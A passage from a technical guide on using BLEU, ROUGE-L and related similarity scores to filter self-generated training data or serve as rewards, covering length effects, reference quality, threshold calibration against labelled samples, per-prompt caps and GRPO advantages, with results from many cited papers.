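The same limit applies to token F1. BLEU's ceiling comes from the brevity penalty if the sample is shorter than the reference, and from precision if it is longer. For a reference of 100 words, the highest possible scores are:

| Words in the sample | ROUGE-L F1 or token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
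| 25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A ROUGE-L threshold therefore also filters by length. At a threshold $t$, a sample can pass only if its length is between $t/(2-t)$ and $(2-t)/t$ times that of the reference. For the threshold of 0.7 that Brack and colleagues used for explanations, these limits are 0.54 and 1.86. BLEU penalizes samples that are too short more than those that are too long, so a filter based on it tends to select longer answers when the references are long.

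Developers should compare the lengths of samples and references before computing any scores. If the lengths differ by a factor of two or more, correcting the mismatch will help more than lowering the threshold. They can ask the model for answers of a given length or write references of the length it should produce.

### How many references

Even good answers by different people have little wording in common. *References Matter* used three collections in which several people had summarised the same documents, and scored each person's summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L scores were 0.29, 0.27 and 0.25. A ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7 would reject almost all of these summaries, although human judges gave the same kind of summaries in the second collection more than 4 points out of 5 on each of four criteria.

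The score also depends heavily on whose summary is scored. In one collection, the best and worst human summaries of a document differed on average by about 35 points out of 100 in ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, while the outputs of all the summarisation systems spanned less than 20 points. With a single reference, a good sample may fail only because its wording differs from one person's.

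Using several references reduces this element of luck, and a sample's score can then be either the highest or the mean across them. Taking the highest score accepts a sample that resembles any one good answer, while taking the mean favours a sample that resembles all of them a little and penalises one that follows an unusual but good reference. The highest score is the more natural choice for an acceptance rule, since a sample needs to be good in only one way, but it is noisier. In *References Matter*, ROUGE with the highest score needed five to ten references to rank summarisation systems as consistently as BERTScore did with one, and taking the mean made the rankings more stable. METEOR and BLEURT, a model trained on human ratings of text, gave fairly stable rankings even with a single reference.

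Stable rankings of systems don't guarantee good decisions about single texts. For individual summaries, the measures correlated at most weakly with human ratings. Extra references helped with summaries by older systems, but not with those by modern language models. The modern summaries were nearly all good, so there were few differences in quality to detect. The same problem arises in filtering when most of a model's samples are already acceptable.

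Adding references also raises the scores. Post found that the same Finnish translations scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. A developer who adds references therefore has to set the threshold again. If some prompts have five references and others have one, the same threshold is easier to pass on the prompts with five, and the training data will over-represent them.

### Who should write the references

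Chang and colleagues tested how well BLEU predicts human choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. They used 889 pairs of answers, leaving out ties and very short or long texts. Chatbot Arena has no reference answers, so they had other language models write them. They then counted how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the user had voted for, which would happen half the time by chance.

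| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 60.9% |
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

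The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model instead of 77.6%, but the difference hardly matters because a sample of 889 pairs has a margin of error of about three points. BLEU with good references was close to the reward models and clearly better than picking the longer answer, but with references from the smallest model it was worse than picking the longer answer.

For ranking pairs of general chatbot answers, replacing a weak reference model with a strong one improved agreement with users by more than 11 points. Changing the measure made little difference, since ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU when each used a single reference from Claude.

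Agreement rose as Chang and colleagues added references, up to five. They started with Gemini and DeepSeek-V3 and added Claude, one of the best single sources, fourth, so the improvement reflects better references as well as more of them. One reference from a strong model came within about two points of the best result, so it is a sensible place to start when references are expensive.

Gemini was among the strongest models, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers under comparison, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between this gap in length and agreement with users. They suggest that a very long reference adds so many unmatched phrases that they obscure the difference between the two answers.

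In a larger set of 18,219 pairs, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Equivalent formulas can look different, and the tokeniser may split equations badly. For problems with a checkable answer, a repaired exact-match rule is the better choice.

### What different references do to training

Chang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using BLEU as a graded reward and changing only the references between runs. They used the 1,000 prompts on which the model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, and averaged the results over four instruction-following tests judged by another language model.

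| References | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 34.3 |
| The dataset's own | 45.3 |
| Five per prompt, from mixed sources | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The dataset's own references, which came partly from people and partly from models such as ChatGPT, did best. Adding four more references per prompt did not improve the results. Differences of a point or two may be noise, but the result for Gemini is too low to be noise, since the model barely improved.

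Length is the likely reason. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, Claude's 300, and o4-mini's and DeepSeek's 400, while training cut off the model's own answers at 512 tokens. Even a 512-token answer would have incurred a brevity penalty against a typical Gemini reference, so the model could raise its score by writing up to the limit, regardless of content.

Agreement with users only roughly predicted these results, with a correlation of 0.34 across the five models that supplied references. Chang and colleagues call this correlation moderately strong, but five models are too few to establish much. The student trained with references from Llama, a small open model, did almost as well as the one trained with Claude's.

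On the same 1,000 prompts, with five references per prompt, using BERTScore as the graded reward gave 44.2, the same as BLEU, while a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L gave 41.6. The best and worst measures therefore differed by 2.6 points, compared with 10.7 for the best and worst references.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They used ROUGE-L and BERTScore as graded rewards for GRPO on open-ended prompts with long answers averaging 185 words. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5.

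| Training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| GRPO, BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |

Training on similarity made both models worse by this standard. Human raters assessed only the larger model, and their ratings barely changed, from 3.21 before training to 3.31 with ROUGE-L and 3.23 with BERTScore. The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 over the whole run.

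A likely reason is that the references were worse than what the larger model already wrote, since imitating them directly lowered its rating by a full point (last row of the table). Some were casual answers from a Reddit forum, and others came from an older OpenAI model. Li and colleagues partly blame the Reddit answers for the poor fine-tuning results. Their starting models had also already been through instruction training, so they had less to gain than the Qwen model in *BLEUBERI*, which had not.

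Bad references also harm evaluation. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) gradually replaced reference summaries with three random sentences from the source document and found that ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgement was sensitive to the change. Datasets scraped from the web may contain references about as poor as these random sentences.

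A developer can test for this with little effort by reading perhaps 50 references next to the model's own answers, without knowing which are the references. If the model's answers are often better, a higher similarity score means a worse answer, and no threshold will help. Before setting one, the developer needs to replace the references with better ones of about the desired length, for example answers from a stronger model.

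### Ranking two answers is easier than accepting one

The 74.2% agreement in *BLEUBERI* shows that BLEU can often identify the better of two answers to the same prompt, but not that a score cutoff can separate good answers from bad ones. Both answers in each pair were scored against the same references, so anything that made high scores easy or hard to reach for that prompt affected both alike. These effects don't cancel when one threshold is applied across different prompts.

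Two examples from the paper illustrate the difference. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer users preferred had a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. Another prompt asked for a verdict on dubious investment advice, in a fixed format. The preferred answer scored 0.087 and the other 0.027. BLEU ranked both pairs correctly, but the preferred investment answer scored lower than the worse population answer, so a threshold low enough to accept both preferred answers would also accept the worse population answer.

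The reference for the investment question was a long explanation, while the preferred answer gave its reasoning in one sentence, so the brevity penalty alone would have kept the answer's score low. Other prompts have low scores because there are many good ways to answer them.

Pairwise agreement also can't show whether either answer was good enough to train on. When both answers are bad, one still wins the comparison, but a filter should reject both. The *BLEUBERI* study fairly directly supports using BLEU as a graded reward in GRPO, because GRPO with a graded reward depends mainly on the ranking within each prompt. To justify a threshold, a developer needs samples from the full range of prompts, each labeled as acceptable or not.

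## Setting the threshold

Similarity scores depend heavily on the task, the references and the software settings, so thresholds don't carry over well from one project to another. A developer has to calibrate the threshold by having people label a few hundred samples as good or bad, then checking how well each possible threshold separates the two groups.

### Calibrating against labelled samples

Calibration takes four steps:

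1. Draw samples from the current model, ideally one for each of a few hundred random prompts. Samples for the same prompt tend to be good or bad together, so ten samples for each of 20 prompts give much less information than one for each of 200.
2. Have a person label each sample as good enough to train on or not, without seeing its score. A second person should label some of the same samples, to show how consistent the labels are.
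3. Score the samples against the references with exactly the settings that the filter will use.
4. For each of several thresholds, count the good and bad samples that pass.

The counts give a yield, a precision and a recall for each threshold. Precision and recall now refer to whole samples, not words. Precision is the share of accepted samples that are good, and recall is the share of good samples that the rule accepts.

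In this invented example, a person has labelled 200 samples and found 60 good and 140 bad.

| Threshold | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Yield | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 140 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 45 | 55 | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 8 | 16% | 75% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 1 | 3% | 83% | 8% |

If the full run has 80,000 samples, each labelled sample stands for 400 of them. The next table shows the scaled-up counts and a 95% confidence interval for the precision.

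| Threshold | Samples kept | Of these, good | Of these, bad | Interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40,000 | 18,000 | 22,000 | 35–55% |
| 0.5 | 12,800 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 57–89% |
| 0.7 | 2,400 | 2,000 | 400 | 36–99.6% |

The last row depends on only six labelled samples. Its precision could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%, so the labels don't show that a threshold of 0.7 gives cleaner data than 0.5. The number of samples kept is also uncertain, with an interval from about 900 to 5,100.

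The developer can improve these estimates with little extra labeling. Scoring needs no labels, so scoring all 80,000 samples gives the exact yield at every threshold. A person can then label another 100 samples drawn only from those above 0.7. If 83 of them are good, the interval for the precision narrows to 74–90%. The developer can then calculate recall as the yield times the precision, divided by the share of good samples overall.

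A common way to choose a row is to take the one with the highest F1, which is computed from these two numbers. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining with Multilingual Sentence Embeddings* (2018) did this to find pairs of sentences in two languages that are translations of each other. F1 made sense there because the task was to recover known pairs, so a missed pair was as much an error as a false one. In the invented example, F1 is 0.56 at a threshold of 0.3, 0.52 at 0.5 and 0.15 at 0.7. Maximising F1 would select 0.3, and more than half of the resulting training data would be bad.

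For self-training, it is usually better to set a minimum precision and use the lowest threshold that reaches it. Here, a minimum of 70% would give a threshold of 0.5. If no threshold reaches the minimum with a usable yield, or if precision barely rises with the similarity score, the similarity measure or the references need replacing.

### Recalibrating as the model improves

The precision of a threshold depends on how many good samples the model produces in the first place. Let $p$ be the share of samples that are good, $a$ the share of good samples that the rule accepts, and $b$ the share of bad samples that it accepts. Out of all samples, a share $pa$ is good and accepted, and a share $(1-p)b$ is bad and accepted. Precision is the good part of the total:

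$$\text{precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

At the example's threshold of 0.5, $a$ is 24/60, or 0.40, and $b$ is 8/140, or about 0.057. With $p = 0.3$, the formula gives 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04), which is the 75% in the table. The next table varies $p$ and keeps $a$ and $b$ fixed.

| Share of good samples | Precision at 0.3 | Precision at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 44% |
| 30% | 45% | 75% |
| 60% | 74% | 91% |
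| 90% | 95% | 98% |

Suppose training raises the share of good samples from 30% to 60%. A threshold of 0.3 now gives data about as clean as 0.5 did before, and it keeps 61% of the samples, compared with 26% at 0.5. A developer who keeps the threshold at 0.5 would throw away more than half of the usable data. The same arithmetic applies to prompts of different difficulty within one round. On hard prompts, where only 10% of the samples are good, most of the samples accepted at a threshold of 0.5 are bad.

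In practice $a$ and $b$ change as well. A model that learns to imitate the references may also word its bad answers more like them, which raises $b$ and lowers precision. So the developer should label a fresh batch of samples after each round, or at least after each large improvement, rather than only estimate the new $p$ and put it into the formula.

The formula also implies that filtering matters less when the model is already good, and some evidence from machine translation fits this. Imankulova, Sato and Komachi (2017), in *Improving Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation with Filtered Pseudo-Parallel Corpus*, filtered machine-made translations by translating them back and computing sentence-level BLEU against the original sentence. Across three language pairs, the filter removed more sentence pairs and improved the final system more where there was less human-translated training data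 and the starting model was presumably weaker.

*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) found a similar pattern with current models. It fine-tuned one 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic data from generators of different sizes, and used ROUGE-L to test the fine-tuned model, not to filter the data. The best filter improved the ROUGE-L score by 0.016 when the generator had 1.7 billion parameters, but by only 0.003 when it had 4 billion. The paper gives two figures, 0.007 and 0.018, for the spread between filters at 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues. Switching from the smallest generator to the largest mattered more than any filter.

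### Fixed and relative thresholds

A fixed threshold requires the same score on every prompt, although high scores are much easier to reach on some prompts than on others. Relative rules instead compare a sample with other samples. The table below shows how many samples each rule accepts in an invented example with three prompts and four samples per prompt.

| Rule | Prompt A: 0.82, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58 | Prompt B: 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.30 | Prompt C: 0.28, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09 |
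|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Top 25% overall | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Above the prompt's own mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Best sample for each prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best sample for each prompt, if at least 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.5, at most two per prompt | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Whether prompt C should contribute anything depends on why its scores are low. If the model can't answer it, the fixed threshold correctly excludes all its samples, while the two purely relative rules would add bad answers to the training data. But the reference may be much longer than the samples, or the prompt may have many good answers that share few words. The fixed threshold would then discard good data. Low scores alone don't show which case applies, so the labelled samples should include some from low-scoring prompts.

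A compromise is to set a separate threshold for each type of task or range of lengths. *SJTU-NICT's Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2020) describes a system whose own translations were filtered by round-trip BLEU, the same kind of score that Imankulova and colleagues used. Its developers noticed that sentences of different lengths were not equally hard to translate back, so they grouped the sentences by length and gave each group its own threshold. The drawback is that every group needs its own labels, so five groups with 100 labels each require 500 in total.

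Selecting the top percentage of samples across all prompts fixes the yield in advance. Within a single batch, this is equivalent to using some fixed threshold, so it favours easy prompts just as much. Unlike a fixed threshold, however, the cutoff rises from batch to batch as the model's scores rise. According to Gulcehre and colleagues, the original version of RAFT worked this way, with a threshold at a fixed quantile of the current samples' rewards.

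A closely related method, *SDA* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), kept a fixed number of samples. It stored the generated sentences with the highest BLEU scores in a buffer, where a new sentence could replace the lowest-scoring one. The models generated sentences without prompts, so the rule could not favour easy prompts. Mixing the buffer directly into the training data raised a BLEU-based test score only from 0.916 to 0.919. The score reached 0.943 when a second network learned to recognise sentences like those in the buffer and rewarded the generator for producing them.

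Another relative rule uses the z-score, which is how many standard deviations a score is above the average. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) filtered records of AI agents doing machine-learning research, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 standard deviations. Lower thresholds gave more data but let in noisier records, and the paper concludes that a small, clean dataset is far better for training such agents. The scores measured how well the agents did their tasks, which is a more direct sign of quality than word overlap. With a noisier score, discarding the same amount of data would improve quality less.

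Gulcehre and colleagues compared fixed and relative thresholds directly in their translation experiments with ReST, because they were concerned that a single threshold could leave hard sentences with no training data. In one variant, they accepted only translations above a given percentile of the scores for the same source sentence. Results improved as the percentile rose, but the gains became small above the 90th. With 100 translations per sentence, that still left about ten for each. In another variant, they placed each sentence's threshold between its mean and maximum score:

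$$t(x) = \gamma\,\max_i r_i + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{mean}_i\, r_i,$$

where $r_i$ are the scores of the translations of sentence $x$, and $\gamma$ moves the threshold from the mean (at 0) to the maximum (at 1). Both variants gave results similar to the single threshold.

This result may not apply to BLEU or ROUGE. ReST's reward model used no references, so differences in reference length or style could not affect its scores. Overlap scores vary more between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality, which strengthens the case for relative thresholds. For general instructions, a reasonable starting point is to keep the best one or two samples per prompt, provided they also meet a low minimum score, and to check both criteria against labels.

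### Caps per prompt

A threshold can select good samples and still produce a dataset dominated by easy prompts. Suppose a developer draws 32 samples for each prompt, and 80% of them pass on an easy prompt but only 5% on a hard one. The easy prompt contributes about 26 training examples and the hard prompt one or two, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the model trains mostly on tasks it can already do.

A cap limits how many samples one prompt can contribute. With a cap of four, the easy prompt contributes four examples while the hard prompt still averages about 1.6, so the ratio falls to roughly 2.5 to 1. The cap removes almost no samples from the hard prompts, since they rarely reach it. Singh and colleagues used a cap of ten on maths and programming problems to reduce this kind of imbalance.

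It can't help when every sample for a prompt fails, though. At a pass rate of 5%, about 19% of prompts have no accepted sample out of 32. These prompts need more samples, a lower threshold or a better model.

When more samples pass than the cap allows, the developer also has to decide which to keep. Choosing at random among them keeps more of the variety that makes self-generated data useful than taking the highest scores does. With an overlap metric, the highest-scoring samples are the closest to the reference, and they may be nearly identical to one another. It may be best to remove near-duplicates first and then choose at random.

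### ReST's rising threshold

Generating samples takes a lot of compute, so Gulcehre and colleagues designed ReST to use each batch several times. They fine-tuned the model on the samples with rewards above a threshold, raised the threshold, and fine-tuned the resulting model on the smaller set that remained. Rewards ran from 0 to 1, and the thresholds came from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A threshold of 0 kept the whole batch. When they used fewer steps, they skipped the lower values.

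They chose 0.7 as the first real threshold because it was at or above the average reward of the model's samples on every dataset. A model that learns to produce samples like those scoring above its average should have a higher average. They lowered the learning rate at each step, since language models quickly overfit small datasets, and kept the original human translations in the training data to stop the model from drifting too far.

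The clearest results come from a German–English dataset with 100 sampled translations per sentence. The scores are average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One batch of samples, no filter | 71.9 |
| One batch, four filtering steps | 77.8 |
| Two batches, three filtering steps | 83.1 |
| PPO with the same reward model | 71.6 |

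Adding unfiltered samples raised the reward by one point, and filtering them added almost six more. Each filtering step also involved up to 500,000 further training updates, so some of the gain may come from longer training instead of the rising threshold.

A more serious problem is that the same reward model both filtered the translations and scored the results. Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the model trained only on human translations, but they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. They rated the version with a single batch highest, even though the reward kept rising with a second batch. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the translations grew less like those it was trained on. There would be a similar risk with a BLEU or ROUGE filter with a rising threshold, which they did not test.

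*Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (He, Gu et al., 2019) relaxed its filter over three rounds of training a translation model on its own outputs. It kept the 2.5 million translations in which the model was most confident in the first round, 3 million in the second, and all 3.8 million in the third. This fits the precision formula, because a better model needs less filtering to produce equally clean data. ReST's schedule is consistent with this because the share of good samples within one batch is fixed, so a higher threshold exchanges quantity for quality. The 2019 paper instead generated new translations in every round.

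Filtering raised BLEU from 18.8 to 20.0 when they trained on human and machine translations together. It made almost no difference when they trained first on the machine translations and then on the human ones: BLEU was 21.8 with all the data and 21.6 with the filtered data. The later training on human translations probably corrected many of the errors that a filter would have removed. A developer with some good human data may therefore gain more from training on it last than from tuning a threshold.

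### ROUGE-L thresholds in self-generated dialogues

In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk*, Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues (2024) directly tested threshold filtering on self-generated text, using ROUGE-L. They had a 30-billion-parameter language model play a client, such as a knight who wants to buy a longsword, and talk to a 7-billion-parameter model playing an agent, such as the shopkeeper. The agent was supposed to follow a workflow of four, six or seven questions, where the client's answer to one question determined the next. They trained only the agent model.

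The method has two thresholds. The first is how similar the agent's line must be to the scripted question for a workflow step to count as completed. The second is how many steps the agent must complete for the dialogue to be selected for training.

Ulmer and colleagues set the first threshold on outside data, using the first 500 conversations of ABCD, a dataset that pairs dialogues with workflows. For each workflow step, they treated the line with the highest ROUGE-L score as the correct match and all earlier lines as wrong. A threshold of 0.33 gave the best precision. Optimizing for recall instead always gave a threshold of 0, which they attribute to noise in the data. But this would happen with perfect data too, because lowering a threshold can never reduce recall.

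This calibration has a weakness, since ROUGE-L itself determined which lines counted as correct. Ulmer and colleagues partly made up for it by annotating 50 of their own dialogues by hand. The automatic step counts correlated with the manual ones at 0.67. Some errors came from paraphrases that scored too low, and others arose because the program required the steps to be in order and the annotators did not. A correlation of 0.67 is fairly good for such a simple measure, but the task suited word overlap unusually well. The agent's prompt contained the next scripted question whenever the client's answer matched an expected one, so the agent had little need to paraphrase.

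They then generated about 9,000 dialogues, fine-tuned the agent on different selections, and had each resulting model hold 100 new conversations.

| Dialogues used for training | Share kept | Mean steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 2.15 |
| All | 100% | 2.22 |
| Random selection | 10% | 2.15 |
| At least four steps completed | 18% | 2.30 |
| At least five steps | 8% | 2.41 |
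| At least six steps | 2% | 2.11 |
| Best 10% by completion | 10% | 2.37 |
| Best 5% | 5% | 2.54 |
| Best 1% | 1% | 2.31 |

Results improved as the filter became stricter, up to a point, and then got worse. Ulmer and colleagues attribute the decline to the small amount of data left, roughly 180 dialogues when the filter required at least six steps and 90 when it kept only the best 1%. A model trained on a random 10% of the dialogues did no better than the untrained model, while training on the best 10% raised the average to 2.37, so the gains didn't come from using less data.

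The small differences in the table mean little. Three repetitions of the random selection varied by about 0.10, and the table doesn't show the spread for the other filters. The evaluation also used the same ROUGE-L step counter as the filter, so a model could score better by following the scripted wording more closely.

Human ratings provide a partial check. Nine people rated 100 dialogues, 20 from each of five models. Their ratings confirmed the benefit of the filter that kept the best 5%, as its model did better than the others in all but one category. The model from the five-step filter was equal to or worse than the baselines on success, following the workflow and overall quality, so the ratings did not confirm that filter's benefit. The raters also scored the model trained on all the dialogues lower in most respects than the untrained one, although the trained model had completed slightly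 more steps.

Differences in workflow length may explain part of the difference between the two filters. A workflow with four questions offers little or no chance of completing five steps, so the five-step filter must have drawn mostly on longer workflows. A fixed threshold causes the same problem across prompts. Requiring a share of each workflow's steps, rather than a fixed number, would avoid this problem.

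Ulmer and colleagues also raised the share of usable dialogues from 1–5% to 5–20% without changing the threshold, by improving their prompts, including the one that gave the agent its next question. When a strict threshold leaves too little data, improving the samples is worth trying before accepting worse ones. When they repeated the whole process, further rounds brought small improvements at first but became unstable if too few dialogues passed the filter.

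### Comparing thresholds by training on them

Labels show how clean the accepted data is, but the developer needs training runs to learn how much data is worth discarding to make the rest cleaner. The developer picks two or three plausible thresholds from the calibration table, trains a model on the data accepted at each, and compares the models on a test that doesn't use the filter's own score.

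This method was already standard for collecting translated sentences from the web. *WikiMatrix* (2019) trained a translation system on the sentence pairs above each of several thresholds and compared the systems. Lowering the threshold increased the amount of data exponentially but let in wrong translations, and the choice mattered most for languages with little data. *Margin-based Parallel Corpus Mining* ranked 64.4 million English–German pairs by similarity and got the best results from the top 10 million. The best threshold lay between the extremes, as it did for Ulmer and colleagues, although these pairs came from the web rather than a model and the scores compared embeddings rather than words.

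Few experiments vary a BLEU or ROUGE threshold in this way. Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2025) came close in *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks*. They had a model rewrite task inputs to make them easier for a language model to process, and rejected rewrites that differed too much from the original. They tried thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 with BLEU, ROUGE-L and a measure based on edit distance, the number of word changes needed to turn one text into the other.

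With BLEU, the threshold made little difference for translation or sentiment analysis. With ROUGE-L, translation results varied without a pattern, while sentiment analysis worked best at 0.5. With edit distance, translation worked best at the strictest threshold. These results don't show that any one value is generally good. They also concern the similarity between a rewritten input and its original, not between a sample and a reference. The main drawback of a strict threshold in self-training is that it shrinks the dataset, which didn't happen here because an original input replaced each rejected rewrite.

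When the threshold defines a 0/1 reward, it must also make some samples pass and others fail. In the calibration example, a threshold of 0.7 accepts 3% of the samples. If all prompts were equally hard, only about 22% of groups of eight would contain both a pass and a failure, compared with 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 99% at 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 gives the most groups that GRPO can learn from, but more than half of the samples it rewards are bad.

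*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) varied a similarity threshold in a task where a model had to infer a user's film preferences by asking questions. The reward was 1 if the cosine similarity between the model's estimate and the true preferences exceeded the threshold. Below 0.80, nearly every estimate received the reward, so it didn't distinguish good estimates from bad ones. Above 0.95, so few received it that PPO could not learn effectively. The final scores were 55.3 at a threshold of 0.85, 42.0 at 0.88, 33.7 at 0.90 and 4.3 at 0.95. This doesn't prove that 0.85 was best, because the evaluation was also pass or fail and a lower threshold may have made it easier to pass, so a fair comparison would need the same test for every model.

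The comparison should include a model trained without any filter, because filtering doesn't always help. In *ALoFTRAG* (2025), a model wrote questions and answers about a set of documents, rated each from 0 to 10, and trained on the pairs where both ratings were at least 8. The filter removed only about 2% of the questions and 1% of the answers on average, yet accuracy was lower with the filter in most cases. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) tried one filter that kept instructions with low ROUGE-L similarity to one another, and another that used a language model to judge quality. Both filters beat random selection, but neither beat training on the full dataset, although the judge's best 4,000 examples came close with less than half the data.

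## Pass or fail, or the score itself as the reward

A threshold turns a similarity score into a pass or a fail. A developer can instead keep the score and give higher-scoring samples more weight. This choice determines whether the model learns from near misses and how much it learns from meaningless differences in score.

### Three uses of one score

The simplest use is the plain filter, which gives equal weight to every sample that reaches the threshold $t$.

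The second use keeps the filter but weights each accepted sample by its score $s_i$, so that fine-tuning minimises

$$L = -\sum_{i:\, s_i \ge t} s_i \log p_M(y_i \mid x).$$

A sample that scores 0.8 then pulls on the model twice as hard as one that scores 0.4.

The third use takes the score itself as a graded reward, with no threshold. Weighted fine-tuning makes every accepted sample more likely, to varying degrees, whereas GRPO makes samples with below-average scores less likely.

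Suppose a model draws four samples for one prompt, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.31, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.52. The mean is 0.3775 and the standard deviation about 0.083.

| ROUGE-L | Filter at 0.5 | Share of weight, threshold 0.3 | GRPO advantage, threshold 0.5 | GRPO advantage, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | Rejected | 21% | −0.58 | −0.81 |
| 0.33 | Rejected | 22% | −0.58 | −0.57 |
| 0.35 | Rejected | 23% | −0.58 | −0.33 |
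| 0.52 | Accepted | 34% | +1.73 | +1.71 |

Weighting by the raw score hardly separates these samples, since the best gets only 1.7 times the weight of the worst. Exponential weights separate them more. With $e^{s/0.1}$, the best sample gets 69% of the total weight, but the 0.1 is another number to tune.

Under GRPO, the best sample gets almost the same advantage with either reward, and the rewards differ only in the advantages they give the other three. The difference is larger if the threshold is badly placed. At 0.3 every sample passes and at 0.6 none does, so all four advantages are zero and the prompt gives no signal. The graded reward avoids this problem because it has no threshold. A plain filter at 0.3 would still train on all four samples.

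A filter produces a dataset that people can read, deduplicate and reuse for another model. GRPO with a graded reward normally uses its samples for one or a few updates, after which they are outdated, so people have no natural chance to inspect them before they affect the model.

### What each one loses

A threshold of 0.5 treats a sample that scores 0.52 like one that scores 0.95, and one that scores 0.49 like one that scores 0.05. The exact relation between the two kinds of reward appears in work by Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. For a reward $r$ between 0 and 1,

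$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 \Pr(r > \tau)\, d\tau,$$

so the average graded reward is the pass rate averaged over all possible thresholds $\tau$. In the example, all four samples pass any threshold below 0.31, three pass up to 0.33, two up to 0.35 and one up to 0.52. Averaging those pass rates gives 0.3775, the mean score. Training on a graded reward therefore amounts to using every threshold at once.

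With a single threshold, training does not reward the model for improving a sample that already passes. Ramasubramanian and colleagues saw this effect in models trained to locate objects in images. With a pass/fail reward, the models did well at the chosen threshold but much worse at stricter ones, and drawing more samples did not make up for the difference. Their method gives extra weight to thresholds that few samples reach. That makes sense for locating objects, where a higher score means a more accurate answer, but with word overlap, a very high score may only mean that the sample copies the reference.

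The graded reward has the opposite weakness of training on differences that may be noise. If the sample and the reference both have 50 words, one more matching word raises ROUGE-L by 0.02. At that length, the gap between the advantages of −0.81 and −0.33 in the table comes from two words, and the sample that scored 0.31 may well be the better answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Scores of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 give the same advantages, although they differ ten times as much. A threshold of 0.5 would ignore the first group, since all four samples fail. But a threshold of 0.33 would split it into two passes and two failures, with advantages of −1 and +1. So a threshold removes noise only from groups whose scores all fall on one side of it.

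*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO. The minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards, so if the noise stays the same, halving the rewards' standard deviation quadruples the minimum error.

Pass-or-fail rewards limit the problem because the standard deviation of a group with both passes and fails can't become very small. In a group of eight, it ranges from 0.33, when only one sample passes or only one fails, to 0.5, when four pass. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) derives this range, a factor of 1.51, and contrasts it with a graded reward for a model that recommends items, where the reward was the share of people who had named the recommended item. If only one of 40 people had named it and the other samples earned nothing, the sample got the same advantage as if all 40 had named it. Averaging a similarity score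 over several references could cause the same problem when only one reference resembles the sample.

In one run with that graded reward, the model drifted uncontrollably from its starting point after about 850 steps. Another model, with a control on list length, trained normally and did as well as with a 0/1 reward, so the amplification is a worst case.

One remedy is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats how these methods handle the standard deviation as the main difference between them. Without the division, each advantage is the score minus the mean. The best sample in the table gets +0.14, while the best of the near-identical samples gets only +0.03.

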